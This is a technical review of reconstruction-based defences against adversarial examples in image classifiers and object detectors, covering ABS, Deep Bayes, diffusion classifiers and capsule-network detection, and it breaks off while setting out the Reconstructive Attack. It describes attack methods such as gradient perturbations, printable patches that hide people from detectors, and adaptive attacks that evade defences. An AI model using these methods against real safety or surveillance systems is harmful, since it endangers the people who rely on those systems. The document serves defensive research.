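# Analysis-by-synthesis defences against adversarial examples in object detection

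## How object detectors are attacked, and what defence by reconstruction means

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a box around it, a label such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors. As with other neural networks, someone can make a detector's output wrong by deliberately altering its input, sometimes with a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

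One family of defences uses the detector's output, or a compressed description of the image, to reconstruct what the image should look like, then compares the reconstruction with the real input. A large difference suggests that the interpretation of the image is wrong. This idea, called analysis by synthesis, comes from theories of human perception.

### From image to labelled boxes

Some detectors work in two stages, first marking regions that may hold an object and then labelling them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard two-stage design. A convolutional network turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a list of numbers describing the part of the image around it. A smaller network then slides over the grid. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the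 smaller network computes an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and four corrections that shift and resize the box to fit the object.

An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors, and many of the resulting boxes cover the same object. The detector reduces their number by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next remaining box. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With an IoU limit of 0.7, about 2,000 boxes remain as region proposals. At test time, the second stage labels up to 300 of the best proposals and refines their boxes.

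One-stage detectors skip the proposals. YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), predicts boxes and classes in a single pass through the network. The first version divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the cell that contains an object's centre is used to detect that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, a confidence for each box, and one set of probabilities over the 20 classes. Multiplying a box's confidence by a class probability gives the score of that class in that box. The whole image yields 98 boxes, and the detector keeps those with high scores. Later versions changed much of the design but kept the single pass. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that learns to output a single box per object and so needs no non-maximum suppression.

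The first YOLO scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 63.4% on the PASCAL VOC test images, and the largest YOLO26 model scores 57.5% on the COCO dataset. The datasets and the rules for calculating mAP differ, so the lower score does not mean that YOLO26 is a worse detector.

To compute mAP, the tester takes all the detector's boxes for one class and sorts them by confidence, highest first. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold and no earlier box has been matched to the same object. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. If the test images contain four stop signs, and the first three boxes are right and the fourth is wrong, precision and recall are both three quarters after the fourth box. Average precision is the mean of the precision at evenly spaced levels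 of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

Tests on PASCAL VOC usually set the IoU threshold at 0.5. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes COCO's rules, which average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so a box with an IoU of 0.6 passes three of them and fails seven.

mAP does not fall when an attack adds false boxes that rank below every correct one, although a falsely detected pedestrian may still make a car brake. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reports success rates for each kind of attack. For attacks that make objects vanish, for example, the success rate is the share of objects detected in the clean image that no box covers in the attacked image.

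### Attack goals and kinds of alteration

An attacker may want the detector to miss an object that is present (a hiding attack), report one that is absent (an appearing attack, also called a creating attack) or give a real object the wrong label (a miscategorisation attack). *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) describes attacks on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN that hid stop signs, cars and monitors, and others that made stop signs, people and traffic lights appear. Chow and colleagues give an example of miscategorisation in which the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella, but its boxes stay in place and it still finds the person and the car elsewhere in the test images.

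The method behind most of these attacks resembles training. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels, with a loss that measures how far the output is from the one the attacker wants. In the attack of Chow and colleagues, each step has the form

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π[ x′ₜ − α · sign(∇L(x′ₜ)) ]

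Here x′ₜ is the attacked image after t steps, L is the attacker's loss, ∇L is the direction of pixel changes that raises L fastest, and α is the step size. The operation Π keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original image. The attacker wants the detector to output an empty list of objects in a hiding attack, and the original list with the stop signs relabelled in the umbrella attack.

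A norm-bounded perturbation can change any pixel, but only up to a small limit. Chow and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Ten steps of an attack designed to cause any wrong output cut the mAP of YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC from 83.43% to 0.56%, and that of Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 2.64%.

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker changes only a small area of the image but chooses the pixels there freely, so the patch is clearly visible and often printable. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch about 40 cm square that hides the person holding it from the YOLOv2 detector. They pasted the patch digitally onto photographs of many people, with random rotation, scale and lighting, and adjusted its pixels to lower the highest objectness score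 in the image. Two further terms in the loss favoured smooth transitions and colours that a printer can reproduce.

When the patch was pasted into test photographs, the detector found 26.46% of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise instead, it found 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains only a little of the drop. A printed copy also worked in front of a camera when held in the right place, though Thys and colleagues judged this from video footage and gave no rate.

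A patch can hide an object without touching it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that makes the detector miss every object in an image, wherever in the image the attacker places it. A defence that inspects only the area around each object could overlook such a patch.

### What changes when the target is a detector

An attack on an image classifier has to change only one label, but an attack that hides an object from a detector has to suppress every candidate box that would reveal it. The YOLOv2 configuration attacked in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) produces 1,805 boxes, five in each of 361 cells. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the picture and moves from cell to cell, so an alteration to the sign has to work in all of those cells.

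*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on pictures of stop signs that an earlier attack had altered to fool classifiers, and both detectors still found the signs. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted that attack to detectors. They minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any grid cell, while varying the sign's size, position and perspective. The resulting poster, laid over a stop sign, fooled YOLOv2 in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. It also fooled Faster R-CNN, which was not used to design it, in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors. They also made stickers that caused false stop-sign detections, a result they call preliminary.

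Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that attacking only the labels also made the boxes less accurate, and vice versa. They attribute this to the layers that both tasks share and to non-maximum suppression, which uses scores and positions together to decide which boxes to keep. If a defence protects only the labels, an attacker can therefore still attack the detector through the boxes.

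Hiding attacks pose a particular problem for defence by reconstruction. Suppose a defence takes each reported box, reconstructs what an object with that label should look like, and compares the result with the image. It may catch the stop sign labelled as an umbrella and the phantom pedestrian. But when the detector has missed a real pedestrian, the defence has no box or label to reconstruct from. To notice the missed pedestrian, it must examine the parts of the image that no reported object accounts for, or look for traces of the attack itself.

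### Attackers who know about the defence

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, classify attackers by what they know about the detector. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it images and observe the outputs. This classification doesn't specify whether the attacker takes the defence into account. Many tests of defences use white-box attacks on the undefended detector, then run the resulting images through the defended system. An adaptive attack targets the detector and defence together.

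Against a defence by reconstruction the adaptation can be simple. The attacker minimises

L + λE

where L is the loss from before, E is the reconstruction error that the defence measures, and λ sets how much weight evasion gets. If the defence is itself a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradient of E in the same way as the gradient of L. The search then favours images that the detector gets wrong and that the defence still accepts.

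Testing a defended detector with an attack that ignores the defence reveals little about its robustness. Chow and colleagues computed adversarial images against Faster R-CNN, and these lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 only from 83.43% to 79.47%. The same method aimed directly at YOLOv3 lowered it to 0.56%. The first set of images failed because they targeted a different system. A detector with a defence attached is also a different system from the detector alone, so an attack that ignores the defence may fail for the same reason.

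Some defences test whether the reported objects plausibly occur together, so a boat in the middle of a road junction raises an alarm. Attackers have already adapted to this kind of consistency check. Nguyen and colleagues list two attacks, ADC and ZQA, that evade it by choosing false labels that fit the rest of the scene.

Adaptive tests also vary in strength, and surviving one is better evidence for a defence when more effort went into the attack. One successful attack proves that a defence can be beaten, but an attack may fail only because the attacker searched badly. For instance, gradients do not pass through a hard threshold, so a simple optimiser that relies on them will stall there, although a better one might get past it.

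### Reconstruction as a test of interpretation

Analysis by synthesis began as an account of how people see. Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, call it a classic idea that perception depends on both the image and prior expectations about its cause. On this account, the visual system looks for the cause that best explains the image given those expectations, which theorists write as Bayesian inference. That would explain why some drawings flip between two readings, since both fit the same lines and expectation decides between them.

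The umbrella example shows why reconstruction is appealing as a defence. A norm-bounded perturbation changes the label, but a person still sees a stop sign. If a defence reconstructs an umbrella from the false label and compares it with the input, the two differ widely, and changing each pixel by a few brightness levels cannot make them match. To pass the comparison, an attacker would have to make the image look like an umbrella, and then the label would hardly be wrong.

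This argument is weaker against a patch, because the attacker can paint anything inside it, including a good picture of a pedestrian. The argument is also weaker when the reconstruction is poor. If a neural network produces the reconstruction, the attacker can target that network too.

Analysis by synthesis also has practical drawbacks. Shi and colleagues used it to steer a network's attention towards chosen objects, rather than for defence. They judged a full search for the best explanation to be extremely computationally intensive, so they trained the network to approximate it. They also found that forcing the network's internal features to generate the image well made those features worse at distinguishing classes.

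Two kinds of network are most often used for reconstruction. One is the autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses the image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the reconstruction error, for example the squared difference between input and output summed over all pixels. Because the code is short, the network learns to keep what its training images have in common, and it tends to rebuild unfamiliar content badly. A plain autoencoder assigns no label, so its error shows that something in the image is unusual but does not test any interpretation of it.

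A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to images in many small steps. Starting from pure noise, it can generate a new image, optionally guided by a label, text or a map of the scene. A defender can also add moderate noise to a suspect image and have the model remove it, in the hope that this also removes the attack.

Defences built from these parts differ widely, and three questions sort them:

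- What does the defence reconstruct? It may be the pixels, the features inside the detector or the relations between objects. Pixels contain everything that the camera recorded, including much that has no bearing on the label. Features are more compact, but they come from a network that the attacker may already have fooled.
- What does it reconstruct from? A label carries the detector's claim into the test, so a false label should produce a false picture. A latent code computed from the attacked image may carry part of the attack with it. A 3D model of the object restricts the reconstruction to shapes that the object can really take, but someone has to supply a model for every class.
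- What does a mismatch lead to? An alarm leaves the system without a usable answer, and a masked area helps only if the mask covers the attack and spares the objects. A new decision is the most useful result and demands the most, since the defence must then find the right interpretation as well as reject the wrong one.

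## A digit classifier that compares its input with a model of each class

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, built ABS, a defence that uses analysis by synthesis throughout. They trained a separate image model for each digit from 0 to 9. To classify an image, ABS finds the best pixel reconstruction that each digit's model can produce and picks the digit whose reconstruction fits best. Its output is therefore a digit rather than a warning that the image may be adversarial.

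MNIST is a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Ordinary networks classify about 99% of them correctly, but Schott and colleagues argued that no existing network resisted small perturbations of every common kind, even on this easy task.

### One variational autoencoder per digit

An ordinary classifier directly learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. ABS learns p(x|y), the probability of the image among all images of digit y, and reverses it with Bayes' rule:

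p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator is the same for every digit, and the ten digits are about equally common, so the digit with the highest p(x|y) wins.

Each p(x|y) comes from a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that also assigns probabilities to images. Its latent code z, eight numbers in ABS, follows a standard normal distribution p(z), so codes far from zero are rare. The decoder turns a code into an image G(z), and the model treats a real image as G(z) plus random pixel noise with standard deviation σ. During training, the encoder maps each image to a narrow distribution q(z|x) over plausible codes instead of a single code.

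Calculating the exact probability of an image would mean summing over every possible code. Training therefore raises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL[ q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ]

The first term averages log p(x|z) over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. Because the pixel noise is Gaussian, log p(x|z) is a negative squared reconstruction error, −‖G(z) − x‖²/(2σ²), plus a constant. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the normal distribution of codes, and so penalises reconstructions that need an unusual code. The two sides are equal only if the encoder's distribution exactly matches the distribution of codes given the image.

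The encoder is itself a neural network that an attacker could fool, so ABS does without it at test time. For each digit y it searches for the best code directly:

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of { −‖G_y(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − KL[ N(z, σ_q) ‖ N(0, 1) ] } + C

Here N(z, σ_q) is a normal distribution of fixed width centred on the candidate code z, and C is a constant. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. With ten digits, that makes 80,000 trial reconstructions per image before the gradient steps.

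ABS then exponentiates the ten scores, adds a small constant to each, and converts the results into probabilities. If no digit fits the image, the constants dominate and every digit gets a probability near 10%. To test this, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and altered it to raise each model's confidence in a chosen digit. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one assigned high confidence to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

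### How far an attacker must move the image

The score for each class depends on the distance between the input image and the nearest image that the class's model can produce. This limits how much an attack can change the score for a given change to the image. Distance is measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Suppose a handwritten "4" lies at distance 4 from the nearest image that the model of "4" can produce, and at distance 6 from the nearest that the model of "9" can produce.

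An attacker now adds a perturbation of norm ε. By the triangle inequality, this changes the distance to any fixed picture by at most ε. The picture of the "4" is then at most 4 + ε away, and every picture of a "9" is at least 6 − ε away. The order can reverse only if

4 + ε ≥ 6 − ε

so ε must be at least 1. In general, the attacker needs at least half the difference between the two distances. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a norm of 1 means turning one pixel from black to white, or changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each. The limit holds for every method of attack, including those that nobody has invented yet.

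The KL term weakens this result. The best picture of the "4" may need an unusual code, while a "9" may get by with a very typical one. If P is this disadvantage, expressed in the same units as squared distance, the order can reverse once

(4 + ε)² + P ≥ (6 − ε)²

A perturbation of 0.8 may be enough when P = 4, and the guarantee disappears when P = 20 because the two classes then start with equal scores. Schott and colleagues account for this in their bound by assuming the most favourable possible KL term for every rival digit.

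The argument also assumes that the search finds the nearest picture. If the search finds a "9" at distance 6 but misses one at distance 5, the real limit in the simple example is 0.5 instead of 1. The classifier relies on the same kind of search, so an attacker might also find an image for which the search fails to find a good "4". Schott and colleagues consider their search nearly exact because it covers only eight dimensions and begins with thousands of random trials. Even so, the bound is a close estimate and has not been proven.

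The bound averaged 0.69 in the L2 norm over the MNIST test images, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with guarantees. The strongest attacks on ABS needed a median perturbation of 2.3. Nobody knows whether a better attack would succeed with a perturbation between 0.69 and 2.3.

### Results on MNIST

Schott and colleagues measured perturbations in three ways. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, the L2 norm is the distance used above, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. They compared ABS with an ordinary network and with a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against L∞ attacks. They also tested ABS and the ordinary network with binarisation, which rounds every pixel to black or white before classification.

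Each cell in the table gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, followed by the accuracy when perturbations must stay within the limit at the head of the column.

| Classifier | L0, limit 12 pixels | L2, limit 1.5 | L∞, limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9 / 19% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% |
| Ordinary network, binarised | 11 / 38% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% |
| Adversarial training | 4 / 0% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% |
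| ABS | 22 / 78% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% |
| ABS, binarised | 36 / 82% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% |

Adversarial training works well against the L∞ attacks used in training but poorly against the others, and under L0 it does worse than no defence. ABS was not trained on attacks, and it performs clearly best under L0 and L2.

Under L∞, ABS keeps only 8% accuracy without binarisation, so its good result there depends on rounding each pixel to black or white. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white to begin with, so rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5. An ordinary network with rounding reaches the same median as adversarial training. Rounding would not work on colour photographs, where intermediate values contain much of the image's information.

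For each image, the table uses the result of the most successful of many attacks. Some of these attacks follow the network's gradient. The search inside ABS blocks exact gradients, so Schott and colleagues estimated them by changing pixels slightly and observing how the scores changed. They also transferred perturbations from other networks and used attacks that need only the final label. One of these, the Boundary Attack, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. It reduced the median L2 perturbation needed to fool the adversarially trained network to 1.4, from the more than 5 that Madry and colleagues had reported.

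Schott and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, Latent Descent, which repeatedly blends 1% of the best wrong-digit reconstruction into the image until the label changes. On ABS it needed a median L2 perturbation of 2.7, while a general attack with estimated gradients needed 2.4. An attack built for a particular defence should normally do better than general ones, so a stronger adaptive attack on ABS may well exist. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of gradients may have given their model an unfair advantage.

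Successful attacks on ABS are unusual in that many of the altered images look to a person like something between two digits. The model's mistakes therefore resemble ones that people might make.

### Deep Bayes and the attack on its features

ABS did not transfer easily to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, it classified only 54% of unaltered test images correctly. Ju and Wagner (2020) extended ABS to house numbers and traffic signs as E-ABS, which was more robust than ABS and adversarial training in their own tests. These tasks are still close to MNIST, since each image centres on a symbol with a roughly fixed shape.

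Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed a faster related method called Deep Bayes, which keeps the encoder at test time. For each class, the encoder generates ten codes. The classifier then averages how well these codes account for the image and the label, weighting each code to correct for how likely the encoder was to generate it. In the variant that proved most robust, one decoder rebuilds the image from the code and another predicts the label from the code.

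Deep Bayes can also reject an input. One of its tests rejects images that have a low probability under the model, and another rejects images whose class probabilities are unusual for the predicted label.

On a two-class task of aeroplanes and frogs, the best variant kept 83.9% accuracy against gradient attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.05. But on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, two of the purely pixel-based versions classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore gave the model features from a pretrained image classifier, VGG16, instead of pixels, which raised accuracy on clean images to about 90%.

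They also tested an adaptive attack on the classifier and the rejection test together. The attack lowered the detection rate, but the classifier then labelled more of the images correctly. They concluded that this attacker could not defeat both at once.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, most of which had already faced some adaptive attack. For Deep Bayes, they first looked at the four terms in each class score: the reconstruction error, the error in the decoded label, and two probabilities of the latent code. Only the label error differed much between classes, so the reconstruction error, which should have exposed a false label, hardly affected the decision.

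They therefore ignored the other terms and attacked the label error alone. Because the codes are chosen at random, they averaged over 100 codes instead of ten while computing the attack. Accuracy fell below 5% both on MNIST, with pixel changes of at most 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255. The rejection test caught only 20% of these images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

A simpler attack then defeated both the CIFAR-10 classifier and its rejection test every time. Tramèr and colleagues altered the input until its VGG16 features matched those of a clean image from another class. The defence calculates everything from these features, so it produced the same result for both images.

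Other defences that check features instead of pixels face the same danger. They are safer if the features come from a network that is hard to manipulate. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching another image in this way is difficult when the network was adversarially trained.

Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the label error has no direct counterpart in ABS, because ABS has no label decoder and scores each digit class by that class's own reconstruction of the input. They leave open whether any of their attacks work against ABS.

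### Why natural images are harder

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, investigated why success on digits does not extend to photographs. They used a flow model, an invertible network that calculates the exact probability of an image, so their results could not be due to a loose lower bound on that probability. The model correctly classified 99% of MNIST images and 84% of CIFAR-10 images, and rejected any image whose probability fell below a threshold.

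Fetaya and colleagues explain this by how little the label contributes to the probability of a photograph. With C classes, knowing the label saves at most log₂ C bits when describing an image, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes, while the whole description takes thousands. A model can therefore learn to describe images very well while almost ignoring their labels. When they paired test images with the most likely wrong label, the probability changed little compared with its normal variation from image to image, so a threshold on probability could not identify the wrong labels.

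Two attacks targeted both the classifier and the rejection test. A gradient attack rarely succeeded on either dataset. A modified Boundary Attack, which started from a real image of the wrong class, failed on every MNIST image but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. Testing with the gradient attack alone would have made the CIFAR-10 model look robust.

To explain the difference, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the blends had much lower probability than real digits, and all the blends passed the threshold in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend from 1,179 pairs passed, although the same threshold rejected about a fifth of the real test images. On average, the model gave the blends a slightly higher probability than the photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without entering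 a region to which the model assigns low probability.

Another experiment placed MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now accepted blends, as it had with photographs. Only the background had changed, and most of the modelling now went into it.

Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a good model does not guarantee protection against adversarial examples in general. They constructed an artificial problem in which the model's probabilities are almost perfect overall but wrong in one small region. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies in a thin shell at its surface. About half of all the data points can lie in such a shell, just outside the faulty region, where a small change moves them into it. Their label then changes and their probability rises, so they pass the rejection test. This result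 is consistent with the ABS bound, which applies to one image at a time and may be zero for some images.

### Diffusion classifiers

Later work returned to photographs with diffusion models, which describe them much better than the older generative models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned one into the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). It adds known random noise to the image and has the diffusion model predict that noise, once for each candidate label. Predicting the noise amounts to reconstructing the image, because subtracting the noise leaves the picture. If D_y is the average squared prediction error under label y over all noise levels, the probability of that label is

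p(y|x) = exp(−D_y) / Σ_k exp(−D_k)

The classifier chooses the label that helps most in removing the noise. As in ABS, the error gives a lower bound on the probability of the image, and the classifier uses this bound in place of the probability itself.

Chen and colleagues showed that with an ideal diffusion model, this classifier would resist every attack in their test. But their ideal model fits both the training and test images, so the result is weak evidence about models that people can train. With a real diffusion model, the classifier was only 35.94% accurate on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

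RDC therefore cleans the image before classifying it. It changes each pixel by up to 8/255, in five small steps, to make the image more probable under the diffusion model, without using a class label. With this step, accuracy under attack rose to 75.67% on 512 test images, against 70.90% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. Accuracy on clean images was 89.85%.

Much of this gain comes from the cleaning step, which reached 71.68% accuracy when combined with an ordinary classifier. Comparing the labels added about four percentage points. The comparison matters more when the attack bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values. Against such attacks, the diffusion classifier alone kept 93.55% accuracy, while the networks trained against pixel changes fell to about 5% or less.

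Chen and colleagues attacked RDC with knowledge of its design, but memory limits meant they could compute exact gradients through the cleaning only when it had a single step. Accuracy under that attack was 69.53%. For the five-step version, they calculated gradients as if the cleaning left the image unchanged. On the one-step version this shortcut was almost as effective as the exact gradient, with accuracy at 69.92%, which supports its use but does not show that it works as well with five steps. A third attack, which searched for images that already had a high probability so that cleaning would leave them unchanged, was no more effective.

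More recent attacks on a related defence give reason for caution. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines purification, in which a diffusion model cleans the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. These defences draw new random noise each time, so the noise in the test differs from the noise the attacker optimised against. When the noise was the same in both, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. RDC also uses random noise when it cleans and classifies an image. Chen and colleagues found that its gradients vary little from one draw to the next, so the effect may be smaller for RDC, but an attack with fixed noise would test this.

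RDC is also slow. A plain diffusion classifier runs the network once for every combination of label and noise level. With ten labels and the common choice of 1,000 noise levels, that means 10,000 runs per image. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer so that one run covers all labels, which reduces the total to about 1,000. Using fewer noise levels hardly affected accuracy on clean images but made the classifier much easier to attack. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a competing purification method, reports that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as that method.

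*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a design that needs less computation and translates the input into one of several fixed label images. In the paper's own tests, its accuracy under attack was about 30 percentage points higher than that of two standard networks. However, the design omits the comparison with the input, so it is no longer analysis by synthesis.

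### From one decision to many boxes

All these classifiers are designed for images of one object and classify each image once, while Faster R-CNN classifies up to 300 region proposals per image. With 300 proposals, the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and 8,000 trial codes per class, an ABS-style search would need 48 million reconstructions per image. RDC would need about 300,000 runs of its network per image, and a self-driving car has to process many images every second.

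Other problems would remain even with faster hardware. Many proposals contain no object, so the classifier would need an extra class for them, and no single model describes the appearance of everything in that class. The classifier could instead reject proposals whose reconstruction error exceeds a limit, but Fetaya and colleagues found that such limits work badly on photographs. Boxes also include background and parts of neighbouring objects, much like the images of digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds.

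Scores from different boxes are also hard to compare. Scores for different labels within one box are comparable because they are computed on the same pixels, but a detector must rank boxes against one another, for instance in non-maximum suppression. A box that is mostly sky is easier to reconstruct than one that is mostly leaves, whatever objects they contain, so a lower error does not make a detection more certain.

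The distance bound does not carry over to detectors either, because it applies to a fixed set of pixels, while an attack on a detector can shift the box or suppress the proposal. The bound also offers little protection against patches. Turning a square of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white is a perturbation of norm 10, ten times the limit in the example of the "4" and the "9".

Some capsule networks reconstruct the input only from the label that the network has already chosen. Doing the same here would remove the factor of 20 for the classes, but the defence would then have no reconstructions from other labels to compare with. It would have to detect a false label from a single reconstruction error.

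## Reconstructing the input from the predicted class

One test requires less computation than ABS because it reconstructs the image only once, from the network's predicted label. It flags the image as a possible attack if the reconstruction differs too much from the input. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed this test in *DARCCC* for capsule networks, a type of image classifier. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) extended it in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* and designed a stronger attack against it. Unlike ABS, the test does not look for the correct label of an attacked image.

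### Capsules and their decoder

An ordinary classifier outputs one number for each class. The capsule networks that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017 output a vector of 16 numbers, called pose parameters, for each class. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, is the network's confidence that the class is present. Its direction describes features of the particular example, such as the slant of a digit.

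To compute them, the network first uses convolutional layers to produce many small vectors, called primary capsules, that describe parts of the image. It multiplies each primary capsule by a learned matrix for each class to get a prediction of that class's vector, called a vote. Routing then combines the votes over several rounds, giving more weight to those that agree with the combined result so far.

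A decoder with two hidden layers turns the pose parameters back into an image. Its input is the ten class vectors, 160 numbers in total, with all but one vector set to zero. In training, the network keeps the vector of the true class, and the decoder learns to reproduce the input image. At test time, the network keeps the vector of the predicted class. The reconstruction is therefore class-conditional, with a latent code of 16 numbers.

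Sabour and colleagues had already added the decoder to improve classification, because it forces the vectors to retain detail about the image. The test therefore needs no extra training. It also needs only one reconstruction per image, compared with 80,000 for ABS.

### Setting the threshold

The test flags an input x when

‖r(v) − x‖ > θ

where v is the vector of the predicted class, r(v) is the image that the decoder produces from it, and θ is the threshold. The distance is the L2 norm, as in ABS.

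Frosst and colleagues set θ to the 95th percentile of reconstruction error on clean validation images. The defence flags images with errors above θ, so the false-positive rate is 5% by design. The calculation uses no attacked images, so the threshold does not depend on any particular attack.

Suppose θ is 5, the distance between two pictures that differ in 25 pixels, each black in one and white in the other. The handwritten "4" from the ABS example is at distance 4 from the nearest picture of a "4" and 6 from the nearest "9". If the network labels it correctly and the decoder finds that nearest "4", the error is 4 and the image passes. If an attack changes the label to "9" while barely changing the image, the error is about 6 or more and the test flags it.

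Frosst and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on how likely an attack is. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a 5% false-positive rate produces about 50 false alarms for every attack. An object detector that applied a test with that rate to each of 300 region proposals would raise about 15 false alarms per clean image.

### Results for ordinary attacks

Qin and colleagues gave the same decoder to two ordinary convolutional networks to see whether capsules make a difference. One divides its last hidden layer into ten groups of 16 units. Each group's sum is the score for one class, and the network passes only the winning group to the decoder. The other network passes the whole layer to the decoder, so its reconstruction does not depend directly on the label. Both networks have the same number of parameters as the capsule network, and all three have similar accuracy on clean images.

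The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). The table gives the undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that the network mislabels and the test accepts. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the stepwise gradient attack described earlier, could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest successful perturbation in the L2 norm. The Reconstructive Attack is the adaptive attack of Qin and colleagues.

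| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Ordinary network, winning group | Ordinary network, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 19% | 28% | 63% |
| MNIST, Reconstructive | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Reconstructive | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
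| SVHN, PGD | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 94% | 90% | 95% |
| SVHN, Reconstructive | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The size of the perturbation may explain much of the perfect result against PGD on MNIST. A change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 8.4, and a decoder trained on clean digits will not reproduce such noise. The noise alone could then push many images over the threshold, whatever their label. Frosst and colleagues found that the test also flagged attacked images whose label had not changed, which fits this explanation. The Carlini–Wagner result also fits, since that attack makes smaller changes and more of its images pass.

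For the same reason, the test also catches other unusual images. Qin and colleagues ran it on MNIST digits with added fog. The capsule network mislabelled 83.7% of these images, and the test flagged nearly all of the errors.

On SVHN, even attacks that ignore the defence usually get through. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the L2 distance, which measures visual similarity less well in colour photographs. Two pictures of the same digit can differ greatly in lighting and background.

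The capsule network usually has the lowest undetected rate, but PGD on Fashion-MNIST is a clear exception. When the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label instead of any wrong label, the order reversed, and the capsule network missed 10% of the attacks, compared with 28% and 19% for the ordinary networks.

### The Reconstructive Attack

In the Reconstructive Attack, an attacker who knows the network's weights alternates between two gradient steps:

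δ ← clip[ δ + c β · sign(∇ℓ) ]

δ ← clip[ δ − c (1 − β) · sign(∇d) ]

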